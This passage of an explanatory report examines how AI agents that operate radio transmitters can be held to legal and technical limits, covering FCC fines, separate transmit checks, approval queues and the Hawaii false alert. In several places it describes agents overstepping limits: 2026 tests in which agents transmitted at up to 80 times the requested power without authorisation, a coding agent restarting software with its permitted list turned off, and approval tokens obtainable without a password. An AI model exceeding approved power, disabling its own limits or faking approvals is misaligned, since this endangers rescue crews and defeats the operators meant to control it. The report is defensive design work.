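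Frawley used a handheld radio five times on the first day and three times on the second, according to ARRL's *FCC Proposes Record $34,000 Fine for Alleged Interference and Unauthorized Transmissions* (2022), a report from the national association for radio amateurs. He called himself "comm tech" and told crews about hazards at a radio repeater site on Elk Butte. On the second afternoon, the operations section chief left the fire, drove to the airstrip that Frawley had given as his location, and told him to stop.

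Frawley admitted using the frequency. He told the FCC that he had worked on the butte since the early 1990s and was "honestly just giving them information". He later argued that he had made six transmissions, that these and the firefighters' replies lasted less than a minute in total, and that he had not interfered with any communication in progress. He asked the FCC to reduce or cancel the fine because he had meant to help, had a good record and could not afford to pay. He also argued that he should have received a warning first.

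The FCC rejected all of this in its *Forfeiture Order* (2025). It found that Frawley had interfered, since the crews could not use the frequency while he was talking. It took the section chief's drive to the airstrip as further evidence of disruption. Neither the length nor the purpose of the transmissions mattered. The FCC treated an act as "willful" if the person did it consciously and deliberately, whether or not they intended to break the law.

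That definition is open to challenge. The order quotes a 1989 congressional report whose examples of wilful and malicious interference include deliberate jamming and talking over authorised users to obstruct them. A warning about a hazard is quite different from those examples, and the order does not identify a specific message that Frawley blocked. But the Commission could rely on an earlier case in which it fined a man for unauthorised transmissions on New York police frequencies. Frawley also did not dispute that he had transmitted without authorisation, which accounted for most of his fine.

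The Commission calculated the fine by the day. It charged $10,000 for unauthorised operation and $7,000 for interference on each of the two days:

2 × ($10,000 + $7,000) = $34,000.

The fine did not depend on whether Frawley transmitted six times or eight. At the same base rates, an agent that did this even once a day for ten days before anyone traced it would result in a $170,000 fine.

The Commission can reduce a fine for good faith, but it reserves this for people who tried to comply with its rules. It gave the example of a broadcaster that found its own violation and began to correct it before an inspection. Frawley's good faith towards the firefighters was not relevant, and the Commission said the violation was too serious for a reduction anyway. It accepted that his finances alone could have justified a lower fine but decided that the threat to public safety outweighed them. An agent's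 owner would therefore do better to switch off a faulty station and fix it before investigators arrive than to explain that the agent was trying to help.

The order does not discuss sections 97.403 or 97.405, so it does not establish their scope. They probably would not have protected Frawley, because he was not in distress and the crews' radio system was working well enough for them to answer him.

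The case is a useful test for an agent because Frawley did much of what a designer might want an agent to do. He had local knowledge that he thought was relevant to the crews' safety, and he reached the people who could use it. An agent that considered only the value of its information could also decide to transmit. It might be harder to stop than Frawley if it did not give its location, which he did.

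### The dissent and the Supreme Court

Commissioner Nathan Simington dissented from the 2025 order, which does not give his reasons. He had no apparent objection to the facts, since he had approved the proposed fine three years earlier (FCC, 2022). Radio World's *Simington Dissents Are Due to Concern Over FCC’s Forfeitures* reports that a spokesperson, when asked about the dissent, pointed to an August 2024 statement in which Simington had called the agency's power to impose fines unclear.

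Simington had promised to dissent from every fine until the FCC settled the limits of its power to impose them, according to Communications Daily's *Simington Vows Dissent From All Cash Forfeitures Post-Jarkesy in Kidvid Fine Opposition* (2024). His concern followed *SEC v. Jarkesy*, in which the Supreme Court stopped the US securities regulator from imposing fraud penalties without a jury.

On 4 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 in *FCC v. AT&T* that the Constitution allows the FCC to issue such orders because they do not bind anyone to pay. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), a recipient who refuses to pay owes nothing until the Justice Department sues and wins a jury trial. The department has five years from the date of the order to sue, and the trial court need not defer to the FCC's findings of fact or law.

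If Frawley has not paid, the department therefore has until about the start of 2030 to sue him. A court could then reconsider whether a deliberate transmission meant to help counts as wilful interference. Until a court does, the Commission's definition is the best guide to how the Commission would treat an agent's owner.

### Police, fire and other licensed users

Police and fire departments generally hold their licences under Part 90 of the FCC's rules, and each department is responsible for its transmitters and for who uses them. Section 90.403 requires licensees to take reasonable precautions against harmful interference, including monitoring the frequency for communications in progress. They must also keep transmissions as short as practical and give priority to messages about imminent danger to life or property.

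Part 90 has its own version of the control point. Section 90.463 describes it as a position under the licensee's supervision where a person immediately responsible for the transmitter is stationed and can turn it on and off. A fire department that puts an agent on its own channel should therefore station someone there. Listening before transmitting would help the department meet its duty to take precautions, but it would not guarantee that the channel was free, as the hidden-transmitter example shows.

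Most licensees other than amateurs and broadcasters have a much narrower emergency exception than amateurs do. eCFR's *Operation during emergency* lets them use their stations in ways their authorisation doesn't specify when a disaster disrupts normal communications. They must notify the FCC as soon as possible, and again when they finish. They may not change frequencies or exceed their authorised power unless the FCC or another law expressly allows it. For example, a utility company's agent could pass evacuation messages on the company's own channel but could not move to the fire department's.

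An organisation that needs another frequency can apply for special temporary authority, a permission that the FCC can grant for up to 180 days. The applicant has to describe the proposed operation, and the permission covers only the frequencies, power levels and dates that the FCC approves. A designer could enter these limits into the agent's software, but would also have to make sure the settings expire when the permission does.

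Federal agencies get their frequencies from a different body, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). The Forest Service, for example, held three NTIA authorisations for 151.145 MHz. An agent that works with both county and federal crews may therefore need permission from two sources. A volunteer group will often find it simpler to give the agent's draft to an operator who is already authorised to use the channel.

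### Who answers for the transmission

When an amateur station's licensee and control operator are different people, they are equally responsible for the station. The FCC presumes they are the same person unless the station's records show otherwise. A volunteer who lends a station to a friend should therefore record who the control operator is, especially if an agent will transmit under the volunteer's call sign.

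The agent cannot pay a fine or lose a licence, so the FCC would have to pursue a person or an organisation. It is uncertain whether the FCC could call an agent's transmission wilful, because an owner who turns on automatic replies acts deliberately but doesn't choose each frequency or word. The FCC could argue that deploying the agent was the deliberate act. It may not need to show wilfulness, because the Communications Act also allows fines for repeated violations, and two violations can count as repeated.

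Part 97 gives the software's developer no role. Publishing code is very different from operating a station, but if a developer runs the agent on its own servers and sends commands to a customer's radio, the FCC might treat it as an operator too. This is an inference, because the agency's rules do not address the situation. Someone who is harmed might also sue the developer under state law for negligence or a defective product. The licensee would still be responsible to the FCC.

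This division makes sense because the licensee is the person who can switch off the transmitter, and other users of the channel need somebody who can do that immediately. Volunteer licensees may still find it unfair, since they can't inspect a commercial language model or predict how an update will change it. A contract can give them a claim against the developer after an incident.

### Emergency dispatch under the EU AI Act

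The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates some of these agents according to their purpose. It classifies AI as high-risk if it is intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, or to dispatch first responders or set their priorities. This would normally include an agent that ranks distress calls for an ambulance service, but not one that reads out river levels.

The high-risk list also includes AI that serves as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An agent would not automatically be covered just because it operates a radio, but one that keeps capacity free for ambulance crews on a mobile network might be, depending on whether it protects people's safety or merely manages network traffic.

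Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. These people must be able to understand the systems' limits, disregard their output and stop them. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Article 12 requires the systems to record events automatically, and the organisations that supply and use them must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months.

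These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them. They will now apply to emergency dispatch and the other listed uses from 2 December 2027, and to high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates from 2 August 2028.

The Act may not apply to a hobbyist at home, because its duties for users exclude personal, non-professional activity. A volunteer group that handles calls for a city's rescue service would find it harder to claim that exclusion. Complying with the Act does not give anyone permission to transmit. An ambulance service in Belgium that meets every requirement for its agent still needs a Belgian licence for the frequency.

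## How can a transmitter be held to fixed limits whatever the agent decides?

A designer can let the agent request transmissions without giving it direct control of the transmitter. Each request goes to a transmit check, a fixed program or circuit that is separate from the agent and contains no language model. The check compares the request with stored limits and allows or blocks the transmission. If a caller tricks the agent into requesting a channel outside those limits, the message still can't go out on that channel.

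Li and Fan separated their laboratory agent from its instrument in the same way. If their program reads back a setting that doesn't match the one it sent, it stops, marks the stored setting as invalid and reports which step failed. A transmit check needs the same safeguard, because a radio may fail to apply a command to reduce power.

### One request and nine tests

Suppose an agent at a flooded school is preparing to request insulin by voice on an amateur channel. The station's licensed operator is present and has stored limits for that channel. The agent converts its message to an audio file and submits it with the settings it is requesting. The limits here are illustrative.

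| Test | Request | Stored limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 146.55 MHz | 146.55 MHz | Pass |
| Place | 4 km from the centre of the incident | Within 15 km | Pass |
| Time | 14:10 | 07:00 to 19:00 today | Pass |
| Power | 25 watts | 10 watts | Fail |
| Signal type | FM voice | FM voice | Pass |
| Duration | 18 seconds | 20 seconds | Pass |
| Share of airtime | 18 seconds, after 30 seconds in the past ten minutes | 60 seconds in any ten minutes | Pass |
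| Station identity | The station's call sign | The station's call sign | Pass |
| Channel busy | Last signal 3 seconds ago | Quiet for 5 seconds | Wait |

The check refuses the request and gives the reason. The agent asks again with 10 watts, and the check approves the request. The check waits two more seconds, and if nobody speaks, it sets the radio, keys the transmitter, plays the file and switches back to receiving.

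*Dynamic Spectrum Access*, a survey of radios that share frequencies, describes a rule-checking program that can answer "yes", "no" or "yes with constraints", such as a limit on power or duration. Lowering the power without asking the agent saves time, but the weaker signal may not reach a hospital. If the program refuses instead, the agent can look for another route, such as a nearby repeater.

The frequency test has to cover the whole width of the signal. An FM voice signal 16 kHz wide and centred on 147.995 MHz would extend to 148.003 MHz, outside the US amateur band. The check should also add the call sign from its own memory, so that the agent can't use someone else's.

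The airtime limit depends on how many agents share the channel. Ten shelters that may each use 10% of the time could fill the channel. If the agents together should use no more than 20%, each gets 2%, or 12 seconds in ten minutes, and the 18-second request for insulin would never fit. A limit of 36 seconds in any half hour allows the same share and leaves room for the message. An agent should not be able to exempt itself by labelling a message urgent, because it may have misheard the emergency.

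### Where to put the check

RadioShaq sets the frequency and keys the transmitter through the radio's data connection, so a switch in the microphone's push-to-talk wire would not be enough. The check has to control the data connection too. It could run on a small separate computer that is the only device connected to the radio. The agent's laptop would send its requests to that computer.

If the small computer crashes, the radio should return to receiving. A hand microphone that works independently of the check would let a person keep using the station. The check can also read a power meter in the antenna cable and stop a transmission that is too strong. This would close a gap in LoopHIL, which calculates power from what the agent's software declares.

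US rules for unlicensed devices already use a similar arrangement. Section 15.202 in the eCFR allows "client" devices that can tune outside the permitted frequencies, provided a "master" device controls them so that they operate only on permitted ones. A master device can transmit without first receiving an enabling signal, so one sold in the United States must be limited to permitted frequencies. In an agent's station, the transmit check would act as the master device and the radio would be its client.

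RadioMaster's simulator would complement the transmit check rather than replace it, because it tests only signal quality.

### The XG programme

Engineers separated choosing a frequency from enforcing the rules long before language models could operate radios. In the 2000s, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the neXt Generation (XG) programme to let radios find and use idle spectrum. According to Aviation Today's *policy controlled radio making room in the spectrum* (2005), DARPA claimed that only 2% of US spectrum was in use at any moment. Regulators would still set the rules, but in machine-readable form.

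In the XG design, one component sensed the spectrum for opportunities to transmit and proposed a frequency, and a separate component checked the proposal against machine-readable rules and allowed or refused it. This separation let engineers improve the search without rewriting the rules, and it let a regulator change the rules without redesigning the radio. Similarly, an agent's owner can switch to a new language model, which may make different requests, without changing the limits on what the radio transmits.

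*XG Dynamic Spectrum Sharing Field Test Results* (McHenry, Livsics and colleagues, 2007) describes how DARPA's contractor tested the radios at Fort A.P. Hill, Virginia, in August 2006. Six vans carried XG radios that could use frequencies from 225 to 600 MHz at about 100 milliwatts. The XG radios had to avoid several kinds of military and civilian radio without knowing in advance the location, power or signal type of those radios. A policy manager limited the XG radios to the bands that US regulators had authorised for the test.

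In tests in December 2006, the XG radios left a channel in less than 500 milliseconds when another user needed it, according to Urgent Communications' *The future is now almost*. The military chose that threshold to suit walkie-talkie users. A person speaking at 150 words a minute says slightly more than one word in half a second, but the first word of a call is often the call sign.

The radios shared frequencies successfully in the test, except on a few occasions when they did not behave as predicted. Gullies 10 to 13 metres deep also blocked signals so well that some transmitters were hidden from other radios. Rules about permitted frequencies could not have solved this problem, because the radios were already on frequencies they were allowed to use.

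XG radios could leave so quickly partly because they interrupted their own transmissions to listen. An agent on an ordinary voice radio could similarly send a 20-second message in four 5-second parts and listen for a second after each of the first three. The message would take 23 seconds instead of 20, but someone who started talking over the agent would wait at most 5 seconds for it to stop, provided the agent could hear them.

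### Later work on shared spectrum

After XG, the US Department of Defense selected several military radio platforms for the technology, according to Perich (2010). *A Semantic Framework for Enabling Radio Spectrum Policy Management and Evaluation* (2020) develops the rule-checking part further with software that stores spectrum rules in a machine-readable form and permits or denies each request to use a frequency.

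Applying the rules correctly does not prove that a radio avoids interference. In *Testing of Policy-Based Dynamic Spectrum Access Radios*, Boksiner, Chang and other US Army and Navy researchers and contractors called the need to test for interference a key open issue for such radios.

In DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, which ended in October 2019, teams built radio networks that used machine learning and other methods to share spectrum. The networks competed in a large emulator that reproduced the effects of real radio paths without transmitting over the air. Teams earned points for delivering data, but their scores also depended on how well the other networks did, so a team could not win simply by crowding the others out.

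In some matches, teams had to protect an existing user and lost points if interference with that user exceeded a set limit. The protected user's equipment could report the interference to the competing networks over a separate data link. Rescue crews' radios have no such link to an agent, so an agent that learned from these reports in an emulator would not receive them at a real fire.

A score also allows trade-offs that a fixed limit does not. Suppose a learning radio gains 10 points for delivering a message and loses 100 for interfering. If p is its estimate of the chance of interference, it gains on average by transmitting whenever

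10(1 − p) − 100p > 0,

which means whenever p is below about 9%. This may be acceptable in a competition, but on a rescue channel it would accept interference in up to one transmission in eleven. A transmit check can rule out the channel altogether, and the agent can still learn to choose well among the channels that remain.

### Forbidden and permitted lists

A check can use a list of forbidden frequencies, a list of permitted ones, or both. The choice matters most when somebody leaves a frequency out, because the agent can then use it under a forbidden list but not under a permitted one. The agent's owner will probably notice a message that doesn't go out, but may never hear about one that interrupts a fire crew.

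RadioShaq uses both kinds. According to RadioShaq's *Response & compliance*, its US forbidden list comes from section 15.205 of the FCC's rules, which protects certain frequencies from unlicensed devices. The section's full list, in eCFR's *Restricted bands of operation*, includes 156.7 to 156.9 MHz, which contains the marine distress channel at 156.8 MHz, and 399.9 to 410 MHz, which contains the frequencies of satellite distress beacons.

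The list has nothing between 150.05 and 156.52475 MHz. This gap contains 155.16 MHz, a public-safety frequency that many US search and rescue teams use, and 151.145 MHz, where Frawley transmitted to firefighters in Idaho. The list also has nothing between 410 and 608 MHz, a range that includes many police and fire channels. For amateurs, the list is also too broad, since it covers everything above 38.6 GHz, including an amateur band at 47 GHz.

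Only the permitted list, the amateur band plan, stops RadioShaq from transmitting on 155.16 MHz. This protection depends on a single setting, with a separate one for software-defined radios. Both are on by default.

A fire department licensed for 155.16 MHz would have a good reason to turn off RadioShaq's list of permitted frequencies. RadioShaq's documented settings let an owner choose among regional amateur plans but not enter a department's own channels. Turning the list off would make 155.16 MHz available, along with every other frequency in the gap. The department would need software that accepts its own list of channels.

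The documentation could also lead an owner to disable the forbidden list by accident. It warns about the two region codes that have no restricted bands, but its table of recommended values for the restricted-region field includes both. The table recommends ITU_R3 for Australia and several other countries, and ITU_R1 for parts of Africa. A volunteer in Australia should choose AU, which the table also recommends.

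### A conversation on a permitted channel

Neither list shows who is currently using a channel. Suppose 146.55 MHz is on the permitted list, and a volunteer on that frequency asks a nurse how many patients need oxygen. If the agent transmits while the nurse is counting, it may block her answer, even though the frequency, power and time are all permitted.

The busy test helps if it waits long enough after the last signal. For example, if pauses between a question and an answer average 2 seconds and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, the share that lasts longer than t seconds is

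e^(−t/2).

About 8% of pauses would last longer than 5 seconds, and fewer than 1% would last longer than 10. But a nurse who has to count patients before replying may take a minute, and an agent that waited a minute after every transmission might never get a turn on a busy channel. People handle this by listening for phrases such as "Stand by", which means that the conversation isn't over. An agent can do the same, but its speech recogniser may miss the phrase, so the agent can use what it hears to extend the fixed waiting time but should not use it to shorten that time.

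Even a long wait can't protect a hidden transmitter, such as the firefighter's handheld in the earlier example. The designer can reduce this risk by keeping agents off direct channels that crews use inside buildings, even when those channels are in the incident radio plan.

### Time-out timers

A time-out timer stops a transmission that has lasted too long. Many radios have one built in, and their owners can usually set the time limit. The timer should be in the radio or in a circuit separate from the agent's computer, so that it still works if the computer crashes.

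Section 97.213 of Part 97 (eCFR) limits a remotely controlled station to three minutes of transmission if its control link malfunctions. That limit is much too long for normal messages on an emergency channel, because nine 20-second reports could be sent in the same time.

A shorter timer can still allow a serious blockage. A 60-second timer would not have ended the Oregon firefighter's accidental transmission, which lasted 55 seconds. Crews need long limits because a trapped firefighter may have to keep talking, but an agent whose messages are limited to 20 seconds could have a 25-second timer. The extra 5 seconds allow for small delays in keying and playback.

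A timer that limits the length of each transmission normally resets when the radio stops transmitting. A faulty program could therefore transmit for 24 seconds, pause for one and repeat this all day without setting off a 25-second timer, using 96% of the channel's time. A limit on the share of airtime prevents this. The example settings file for RadioShaq contains neither limit, so an owner would have to add both outside the software.

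### Permissions that expire

Fixed limits can become wrong while the agent is running. One solution is to make permission to transmit expire unless someone renews it.

Commercial networks in the US 3.5 GHz band already work this way. They share the band with military radars, and automated databases called spectrum access systems tell each base station which frequencies it may use. A base station has to keep contacting its database. Under the industry specification, each reply allows it to transmit for at most 240 seconds. If no further reply arrives, it has 60 seconds after that to stop, so it goes silent within

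240 + 60 = 300 seconds

of the last reply. The system does not need to reach a base station to silence it, which matters if the link between them has failed.

*Field trial of the 3.5 GHz citizens broadband radio service* (2017) tested how quickly a live mobile network could leave its frequencies under this kind of control. It found that commercial equipment could realistically meet the time limits, and it proposed ways to make the move up to 70% faster.

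The same design is harder to use in a disaster. Five minutes is a long time to wait for a rescue channel, but a shorter permission needs more frequent renewals over links that may already be failing. When a base station loses contact with its database, it can stop transmitting and leave its customers without data for a while, but a shelter's agent might have to stop just when the internet has failed and people need the radio most.

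How long a permission lasts could therefore depend on the channel. An agent might have 12 hours on a data channel set aside for weather readings but only 10 minutes on a channel where it could interrupt people. When the shorter permission expires, the agent can keep listening and drafting messages for a person to send.

### Using the incident radio plan as the permitted list

The incident radio plan is a good source for the permitted list, because the communications unit leader has already chosen its channels to avoid conflicts. The plan's form, ICS 205, gives the period the plan covers. For each channel, it lists the users, the purpose, the receive and transmit frequencies, whether the signal is analogue or digital, and the access tone, which many repeaters require before they retransmit a signal.

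A designer can use these entries for the frequency, time and signal-type tests. The form has no standard fields for power, maximum message length or share of airtime, and it doesn't define the geographic area where the agent may transmit, so someone would have to add these limits.

The permitted list should include only the channels in the plan that the agent needs. A plan may contain ten channels, including command and medical ones, of which an agent needs only one or two. The communications unit leader could mark each channel "listen only", "after approval" or "agent may transmit", with "listen only" as the default. The mark would not replace a licence, so the leader would also have to confirm that the station is authorised to use the channel.

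The leader or a radio technician could then prepare a file for the transmit check and sign it digitally, so the check can confirm who approved the file and that nobody has altered it since. A second person should compare the file with the form before the file is sent, because a digital signature can't reveal a typing error such as 155.610 MHz instead of 155.160 MHz. At an amateur station outside the incident organisation, the licensed operator would do this work.

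Volunteers could save time by having a language model copy a photographed form into the file, but the model's errors would then end up in the limits meant to contain them. If volunteers do this, a person needs to compare every number with the original.

### What can still get past the check

**Stale plans.** Suppose the signed file covers 07:00 to 19:00, and at 14:00 the communications unit leader gives the agent's channel to a search team. The leader announces the change by voice, and the crews retune their radios. The transmit check can't act on the announcement because it can't tell a real order from a false one, so it could keep allowing the agent to use the search team's channel for another five hours. Permissions that expire after 30 minutes would cut this to half an hour at most, but renewing them requires a working link.

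**Wrong locations and clocks.** Some location errors are so large that they are harmless. If somebody leaves out the minus sign in a longitude, a shelter in Missouri appears to be in western China, and the check blocks every transmission. An old position is more dangerous. If a volunteer moves a station 40 km and the satellite receiver can't get a signal indoors, the software may keep using the last position, which is still inside the permitted area. The check should therefore reject any position older than a set limit. A wrong clock can similarly make yesterday's plan look current.

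Even a correct antenna position does not show how far the signal will reach. A station on a ridge one kilometre inside the boundary may be heard across the next county, so the power limit should depend on the site.

A limit isn't fixed if the agent can change it. In RadioShaq, environment variables (settings supplied when a program starts) override the configuration file, so making the file read-only would not protect the permitted list. A general coding agent with access to the same computer could restart the program with the list turned off, perhaps while trying to fix a failed transmission. RadioShaq's documentation doesn't describe any tool that lets its own model do this.

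Another weak point in RadioShaq's network interface is the secret value it uses to verify the credentials of anyone who sends it a request, because the default value is public. The documentation tells owners to change it, but if an owner forgets, a stranger on the same network may be able to create valid credentials and submit requests.

A separate transmit check solves most of these problems if the agent can send it requests but can't change its limits. Updating the limits could require a signed file and a physical switch on the device. If the station is on a remote hill, the switch is a nuisance to reach, so the owner might accept the signature alone.

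A false message can pass all nine tests. For example, an agent could transmit "Shooter at Town Hall", which takes about two seconds to say, on a permitted channel, at the right power, with a valid call sign and when nobody else was talking. Part 97 prohibits false or deceptive messages, but a program that compares frequencies and times can't determine whether there is a shooter.

A designer can restrict what the agent may send without a person's approval. For example, a station that reports river levels could use a fixed sentence and fill in a number directly from a sensor. An automatic check could reject a level of 150 metres as impossible, although it would still pass 5.1 metres when the true level was 1.5. Free text has no such limits, so a person should approve it before it goes on the air.

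## How can a person stop or overrule the agent in time?

A false report can pass every test in a transmit check, so a person may need to judge whether the agent should send it. That person can approve each message in advance, watch the agent and interrupt it, or cut off the transmitter.

| Type of control | What the person must know | Time to act | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each message | What the caller said, and the exact words, channel and power the agent proposes | As long as the message can wait | Nothing goes out |
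| Watching and interrupting | What the agent is sending, and what it should be sending | Seconds | The transmission continues |
| Cutting off the transmitter | That the station is causing trouble, and where the switch is | Seconds, if the station is blocking a channel | The station can keep transmitting |

Using a cut-off requires the least knowledge. Someone who walks into a command post can tell that a radio is stuck transmitting without knowing anything about the message.

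### RadioShaq's four reply modes

RadioShaq's owner chooses one of four modes for answering calls by voice.

| Mode | What the software does after a call | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| listen_only (the default) | Transcribes the call | Nothing goes out |
| confirm_first | Holds a proposed reply for approval | Nothing goes out |
| confirm_timeout | Holds a proposed reply for 30 seconds by default | The reply goes out |
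| auto_respond | Sends the reply | The reply goes out |

RadioShaq's description of its timed mode, confirm_timeout, is "Auto-send after a timeout if not rejected", so a reply goes out unless the operator rejects it in time. Someone could easily misread the name to mean that an unconfirmed reply expires. If an operator left the desk for ten minutes to carry stretchers, the station might answer every call in the meantime.

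The 30 seconds also include the time the operator takes to notice the reply. RadioShaq's *API Reference* lists commands for viewing, approving and rejecting pending voice replies, but describes no sound or notification when one arrives. If the operator's screen checked for new replies every 15 seconds, an average of 7.5 of the 30 seconds, and at most 15, would pass before a reply appeared.

An operator can change the voice settings while the station is running, but RadioShaq doesn't save those changes to the configuration file. Suppose the file specifies automatic replies, and an operator switches the station to listen-only mode after a fire crew complains. If the program crashes and restarts, it will probably go back to automatic replies. Automatic restarts are on by default when RadioShaq runs under PM2, a program that keeps other software running. To keep the station in listen-only mode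 after a restart, the operator also has to change the setting in the file.

### Which messages wait for approval

RadioShaq has a separate approval queue for emergency messages sent by SMS or WhatsApp. If the owner turns this function on and requires approval, each message waits on a web page that shows the text and the recipient's phone number, where the operator can approve or reject it. The documentation describes no time limit after which the software sends the message anyway, so a message the operator ignores is not sent. An operator who also handles timed voice replies has to remember that those go out unless someone stops them.

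The web interface checks for pending messages every 15 seconds. It plays two beeps when the number waiting rises from zero, and can show a browser notification if the operator has allowed it. But according to RadioShaq's description, neither alert repeats when another message arrives while one is already waiting. If an operator leaves a request for blankets in the queue, a later request for an ambulance could arrive without triggering either alert.

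This queue does not cover radio transmissions.

| Route | Approval step in the documentation |
|---|---|
| Emergency SMS or WhatsApp | Emergency queue, if the owner requires approval |
| Voice reply to a caller | Separate voice queue, in confirm_first and confirm_timeout |
| Speech or a recording that the model sends with its radio tool | None |
| Typed text or a stored transcript that a user or program sends to the radio as speech | None |
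| Relay transmitted on another band (off by default) | None |
| Radio reply from the internal message queue | None |

If the model uses its radio tool to call for an ambulance, the software checks the band and other compliance rules, but no person has to approve the message. An owner who sees the emergency page working could wrongly assume that every urgent message needs approval.

Approval also has to come from a person. RadioShaq's software accepts any approval sent with a valid access token, a digital pass that identifies the user. The documented token request includes a name, a role and a station but no password. Unless the owner restricts who can request a token, another program on the network might obtain one and approve messages in the operator's name. RadioShaq doesn't document a tool that lets its own model do this. A physical approval button connected to the transmit check would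 be harder for software to trigger and would cover every route to the radio.

### When the agent exceeds what a person approved

An agent may send a different transmission from the one a person approved. In the 2026 tests by Shah and colleagues, which included some of the most advanced models available, agents with ordinary tools transmitted at up to about 80 times the requested power without authorisation. Someone who had approved a one-milliwatt signal would not have known about the change.

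The transmit check can prevent this by storing the approved recording with its channel and power, then refusing to transmit anything that differs. Approval should also expire, because a message that a road is open may be correct when the operator approves it but wrong ten minutes later, when the channel becomes free.

### How many requests one person can handle

Approval takes time, and the delay grows quickly when the operator is busy. Suppose an operator can clear 3 requests a minute, or one every 20 seconds on average. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random, the time each one needs varies randomly, and the operator handles them in order. The average time from a request's arrival to a decision is

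W = 1 / (μ − λ),

where μ is the number of requests the operator can clear per minute and λ is the number that arrive.

| Requests per minute | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30 seconds |
| 2 | 1 minute |
| 2.7 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 2.9 | 10 minutes |

At 3 requests a minute the operator has no spare capacity, and the queue keeps growing.

Ten shelters that each send a report every five minutes produce two requests a minute. Adding three more shelters would raise the average delay from one minute to two and a half minutes, and adding a fourth would raise it to five minutes. A coordinator who adds shelters one at a time may not notice the problem until the operator is overloaded.

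Timed approval hides this overload, because replies go out whether or not the operator has reviewed them. Under the same assumptions, with 2 requests a minute and a 30-second limit, about a third of replies would go out before the operator decided. This assumes that the operator sees each reply immediately and skips any already sent.

Handling urgent messages first makes decisions on them much faster. If 0.2 of the 2.7 requests per minute are urgent, and the operator sets routine work aside for them, the average time to a decision on an urgent request falls to about 21 seconds. The agent might label the wrong messages urgent, but the operator still decides what goes out.

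### The Hawaii missile alert

People can also confirm a false message because they believe it. On 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent a false ballistic missile warning to phones, televisions and radios across the state. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents the FCC's preliminary findings about what went wrong.

The night-shift supervisor had decided to run a surprise drill as the day shift took over. The day-shift supervisor misunderstood the plan and was not in place to oversee it. At 8:05 a.m., the night supervisor telephoned the day shift, pretending to be US Pacific Command, and played a recording. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included "this is not a drill", a sentence from the script for a real alert.

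Three warning officers heard the recording on a speakerphone. The one at the alert terminal later reported hearing "this is not a drill" but not "exercise", while the other two reported recognising the drill. At 8:07, the officer at the terminal chose a live alert from a menu that listed live and test alerts together, then clicked yes when the software displayed "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The software used the same question for tests and did not show the text of the alert again.

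The officer refused to speak to the FCC, so Wiley could not fully assess the claim that the officer had thought the threat was real. The final report accepted the claim, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. If the officer did believe a missile was coming, the confirmation prompt could hardly have helped, because someone who believes the threat is real will answer yes. The prompt is more useful for catching a click on the wrong button.

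The agency did not require anyone else to check the alert. A document published by the Senate Commerce Committee concludes that a second officer's sign-off would have prevented the alert, because only the sender thought the threat was real. This is convincing because the other officers had heard the recording. But a colleague who had just walked in and seen only a missile warning on the screen might have approved the alert too.

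A second person who checks an agent's message should hear the original call, preferably before reading the agent's transcript. Hawaii's emergency management agency now requires two people for both tests and real alerts, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018). Requiring two people for every shelter report would double the staff time, but it makes sense for an evacuation order or any other message that could send crews or residents into danger.

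### The 38 minutes to a correction

The agency had its first sign of the mistake within a minute, when the alert sounded on the phone of the officer who had sent it. By 8:10, the governor and Pacific Command knew there was no missile. At 8:12, the agency cancelled retransmission of the alert, but this did not remove it from people's phones or send them a correction.

The agency posted a correction on Facebook and Twitter at 8:20. The governor shared it four minutes later and said he couldn't do it sooner because he didn't know his Twitter password. Meanwhile, calls from the public congested the agency's phone lines. Staff met at 8:27 to discuss how to issue a correction over the alert systems, then called FEMA to confirm which type of message to use. They began preparing the correction at 8:31 and sent it at 8:45, 38 minutes after the false alert.

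The agency had no procedure for correcting a false alert, but it has since written a template. An agent's operator can also prepare a correction in advance, such as "Disregard the last message from this station. There is no fire at Mill Street," which takes about six seconds to say. The operator would fill in the incident and add the station's call sign.

A correction may not restore people's trust. Fowlkes (2018) told Congress in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* that the false alert had damaged the credibility of alert messages, which could be dangerous in a real emergency. Similarly, crews who have heard an agent falsely report a fire may hesitate when it reports a real one.

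### Approving out of habit

An operator who has approved 199 correct messages will expect the 200th to be correct too, and will be tempted to approve it without reading it. If one message in 200 is wrong and each takes 20 seconds to review, the operator has to concentrate for about 67 minutes to catch a single error.

Hawaii's warning officers worked under similar conditions. Their agency had run six missile drills in the eight days before the false alert, according to KSL's *Botched Hawaii missile alert prompts advice on alert drills*, and the FCC concluded that frequent drills and weak safeguards had made such an alert more likely. Wiley also criticised the software's ready-made templates for making it easy to click through without concentrating on the text. The case does not measure the effect of habit, because the officer reported acting on a mistaken belief. Nobody appears to have measured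 how often people who supervise radio agents approve a wrong message.

Automation bias could make these errors harder to catch. An operator who reads "shooting at" while listening to a noisy recording may hear those words even if the officer said "show me out at". Playing the recording before showing the transcript should reduce this risk. For an address, the operator could also type the house number they hear, and the software could compare it with the agent's version.

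If such a check adds 5 seconds to each request, the operator can clear only 2.4 requests a minute instead of 3. With 2 requests arriving each minute, the average time to a decision rises from 1 minute to 2.5. It would be better to use this check only for details that determine where crews go, and to let a simpler system handle routine sensor readings.

An operator may feel that approving an alarming message is the cautious choice, because rejecting a real report of a shooting could lead to deaths. The school officials in Mount Vernon, Missouri, faced much the same choice when they activated their emergency plan after CrimeRadar's false alert. An operator needs an option besides sending the report as fact or discarding it, such as telephoning the dispatcher and playing the recording.

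### Interrupting a message on the air

Interrupting the agent does little to stop a short false message. "Shooter at Town Hall" takes about two seconds to transmit, which is too short for most people to recognise the mistake and press a button. Interrupting is more useful against a long report, repeated replies or a stuck transmitter. Stopping a 20-second report after 5 seconds frees 15 seconds of airtime for other users.

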